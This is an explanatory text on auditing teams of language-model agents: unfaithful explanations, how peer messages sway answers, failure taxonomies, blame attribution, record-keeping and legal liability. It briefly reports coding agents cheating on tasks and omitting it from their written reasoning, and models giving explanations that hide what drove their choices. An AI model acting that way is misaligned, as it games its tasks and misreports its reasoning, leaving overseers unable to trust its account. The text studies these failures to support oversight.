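A user who reads every message might still not learn why the agents behaved as they did. In the Minecraft experiment, an agent called Ada became the de facto leader, and the others asked it for approval. Y Combinator attributes this to Ada being at the top of the agents' directory. Someone who read only the requests for approval might reasonably conclude that Ada had earned the position.

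Citations can also mislead a user about how an answer was reached. Claude's Research feature adds them after the lead agent has written the report, so they help a reader check a claim, but the cited passage may not be the one that led an agent to make it.

Stated reasons are also unreliable. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. More troublingly, Hu and colleagues' coding agents often left their cheating out of their written reasoning.

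A developer can test a judge's stated reason by removing it from the arguments. If the stated reason for choosing thiamine is the eye movements, the developer can delete that point from the thiamine arguments and run the judge again. A switch to lorazepam suggests that the point mattered. If the judge still picks thiamine, the point was not necessary, although it may have contributed. Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical input, so the developer has to run both versions several times.

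Even agreement can be misleading, because agents' answers can match while their reasoning conflicts. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Wang and Yang on such cases. Suppose one agent answers thiamine because it recognises the brain disorder, and another because it believes the patient is in withdrawal and that heavy drinkers should get the vitamin as a precaution. A vote would count both as support for the same answer, but the first diagnosis calls for urgent high doses into a vein, while the second agent might recommend much less.

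### Which message changed an agent's answer?

In experiments published in October 2026, Batra and colleagues studied what makes an agent change its answer. They ran teams of three identical agents on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, using three open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. In a control condition, the agents had the same number of rounds to reconsider but did not see one another's responses.

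The researchers took responses in which an agent had changed its answer to a question with fixed options. They deleted the reasoning the agent had written in that round and checked which option the model then favored. The table shows how often the model already favored the new answer without that reasoning.

| Model | After reading peers | After reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
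| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the changes during debate, then, the model favored its new answer before it had written any explanation, so the explanation in the log often came after the choice it appears to justify. But what a model writes can still change its early preference. When the researchers gave Qwen some of its own reasoning about an unrelated question before asking for its answer, the gap between the two conditions shrank from 43.0 to 4.6 points. Neutral filler of the same length barely changed the gap.

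They also measured which part of a peer's message had the most influence, using

margin = log P(peer's answer) − log P(own previous answer)

A message that raises the margin by d multiplies the odds of the peer's answer over the agent's own by eᵈ. For Qwen, the peer's answer alone raised the margin by 0.59, and the peer's reasoning alone raised it by 1.31. If an agent choosing between these two answers had a 20 percent chance of switching, the peer's answer alone would raise that chance to about 31 percent, and the reasoning alone to about 48 percent. The reasoning an agent reads therefore matters a great deal, even if the reasoning it then writes often does not.

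The labels on a message also affect how much it sways an agent. Presenting a peer's response as the agent's own previous one, with the wording unchanged, multiplied the odds in favor of that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Describing a peer's track record as strong instead of poor multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 6.7. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public had little effect in two models but doubled the odds in Gemma. A log that saves the agents' messages but not the names and descriptions attached to them may therefore omit part of what led to the answer.

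With an open model, researchers can look inside the network for the influence of peers' messages. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of a text. When Batra and colleagues blocked attention to the peers' messages, this removed all the measured influence in Llama and Gemma but only 80 percent in Qwen, where most layers carry information forward by another route. Users of closed models can't run this test.

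Any developer can check whether a message influenced an agent by removing it and running the agent again. With eight agents that each read seven peers, testing every message once takes 56 extra calls per round, so the method is better suited to investigating one bad answer than to everyday use. It can also miss a cause, because if two peers made the same point, removing either message alone may change nothing.

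### Which agent caused the failure?

After a wrong answer, the developer needs to know what to repair. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures they found in teams of agents into 14 types in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). The types fall into three groups:

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Task and role design | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring the assigned role; repeating finished steps; losing earlier parts of the conversation; not knowing when to stop |
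| Work between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The list is useful for checking a log, and different types of failure may need different repairs. An agent that repeats finished steps may need better access to the team's record, while one that withholds information may need a different report format. If the judge reads all eight medical arguments and picks lorazepam, the closest type is incorrect checking. But no type covers the five agents' original mistake, which was a wrong belief about medicine rather than a failure of teamwork.

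Finding the responsible agent and step in a particular log is much harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested language models on this task, using failed runs from 127 teams. The best method named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent. At that accuracy, an automatic diagnosis could help a person decide where to start reading the log, but not which agent to replace. These results are over a year old, and later models may well do better.

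Part of the difficulty is deciding what it means for a step to cause a failure. Zhang and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. That works well for a chain of steps, in which one wrong number ruins everything after it, but badly for a vote. If lorazepam wrongly wins by five to three, correcting any one of the five agents produces only a four-to-four tie, so no single mistake was decisive. If a judge chose lorazepam, correcting the judge alone would have fixed the answer, so the method could assign the judge all the blame even though five agents had made the same error first.

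### What should the record contain?

A useful record is much shorter than a full log and includes information that the finished answer leaves out. The table shows what such a record might contain for the medical question if the agents don't exchange arguments and the judge's ranking produces the correct answer.

| Entry | Medical question |
|---|---|
| Team | Eight copies of one model, with the same model as judge |
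| First answers | Lorazepam 5, thiamine 3 |
| Answers after discussion | No discussion |
| Judge's ranking | Thiamine, thiamine, lorazepam, thiamine, then four lorazepam |
| Rule for choosing | Weights from 8 down to 1: thiamine 20, lorazepam 16 |
| Reported answer | Thiamine |
| Judge's stated reason | Only thiamine accounts for the eye movements |
| Dissent | Five agents attribute the confusion to alcohol withdrawal |
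| Sources and checks | None; the agents relied on their training |

The software should save each agent's first answer before any agent reads another's work, because agents may change their answers during discussion. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, 94 to 99 percent of the teams that disagreed at the start ended up unanimous, compared with about 36 percent when agents reconsidered alone. Most teams that began split two to one and became unanimous adopted the majority's answer. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after three rounds of debate than after three rounds of reconsidering alone. If discussion had persuaded the three agents that chose thiamine to switch, a record of the final vote would show eight votes for lorazepam and no sign that any agent had first given a better answer.

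The entry about the team helps the reader interpret the vote count. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so a five-to-three split among them is much weaker evidence than the same split among eight doctors, and it does not mean that lorazepam has a 62.5 percent chance of being right. The software can record which agent wrote each candidate answer and still hide the names from the judge.

The doctor needs only a few lines of this: the answer is thiamine, the judge chose it because thiamine deficiency would explain the eye movements, five of eight agents preferred lorazepam, and no agent consulted a source. That is enough to suggest looking up the guidelines for confusion with abnormal eye movements. The developer can keep the full arguments, the instructions, the model versions and the exact text each agent received for later investigation. This log may contain a patient's medical details,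 so there is good reason to limit who can read it.

The judge's stated reason may still not be the real one. But software can record the first answers, the ranking and the rule without relying on a model's explanation, and anyone can recalculate the result from that record.

### Who answers for an error?

An agent cannot compensate anyone for a mistake, so responsibility for the reported answer has to rest with people and companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, a chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved only one chatbot, but there is no obvious reason to treat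 a company differently because it uses several agents and a judge agent.

Several parties may share responsibility for a medical error. The doctor who orders lorazepam is usually still responsible for that decision, the hospital for how its staff use the system, and the company that built the team of agents for how the team was designed and tested. The supplier of the underlying model is less directly involved, and its liability depends heavily on its contracts and local law. A company that hid a five-to-three split behind a confident answer would be in a weaker position than one that displayed it, because the doctor would have had no warning that the answer needed checking.

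The company can also use the record to decide what to fix. If no agent proposed thiamine, the company should work on the agents, but if three proposed it and the judge did not choose it, the company should start with the judge.
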